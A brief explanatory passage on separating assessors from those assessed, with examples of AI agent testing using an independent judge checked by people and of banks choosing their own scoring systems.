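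Separation is more practical when the person reading an assessment isn't the one being assessed. A company that tests AI agents can use a judge from a different developer and have people check a sample of its verdicts. A bank can refuse scores that applicants send in and instead use a system it has chosen and tested, so applicants can't pick their best result.
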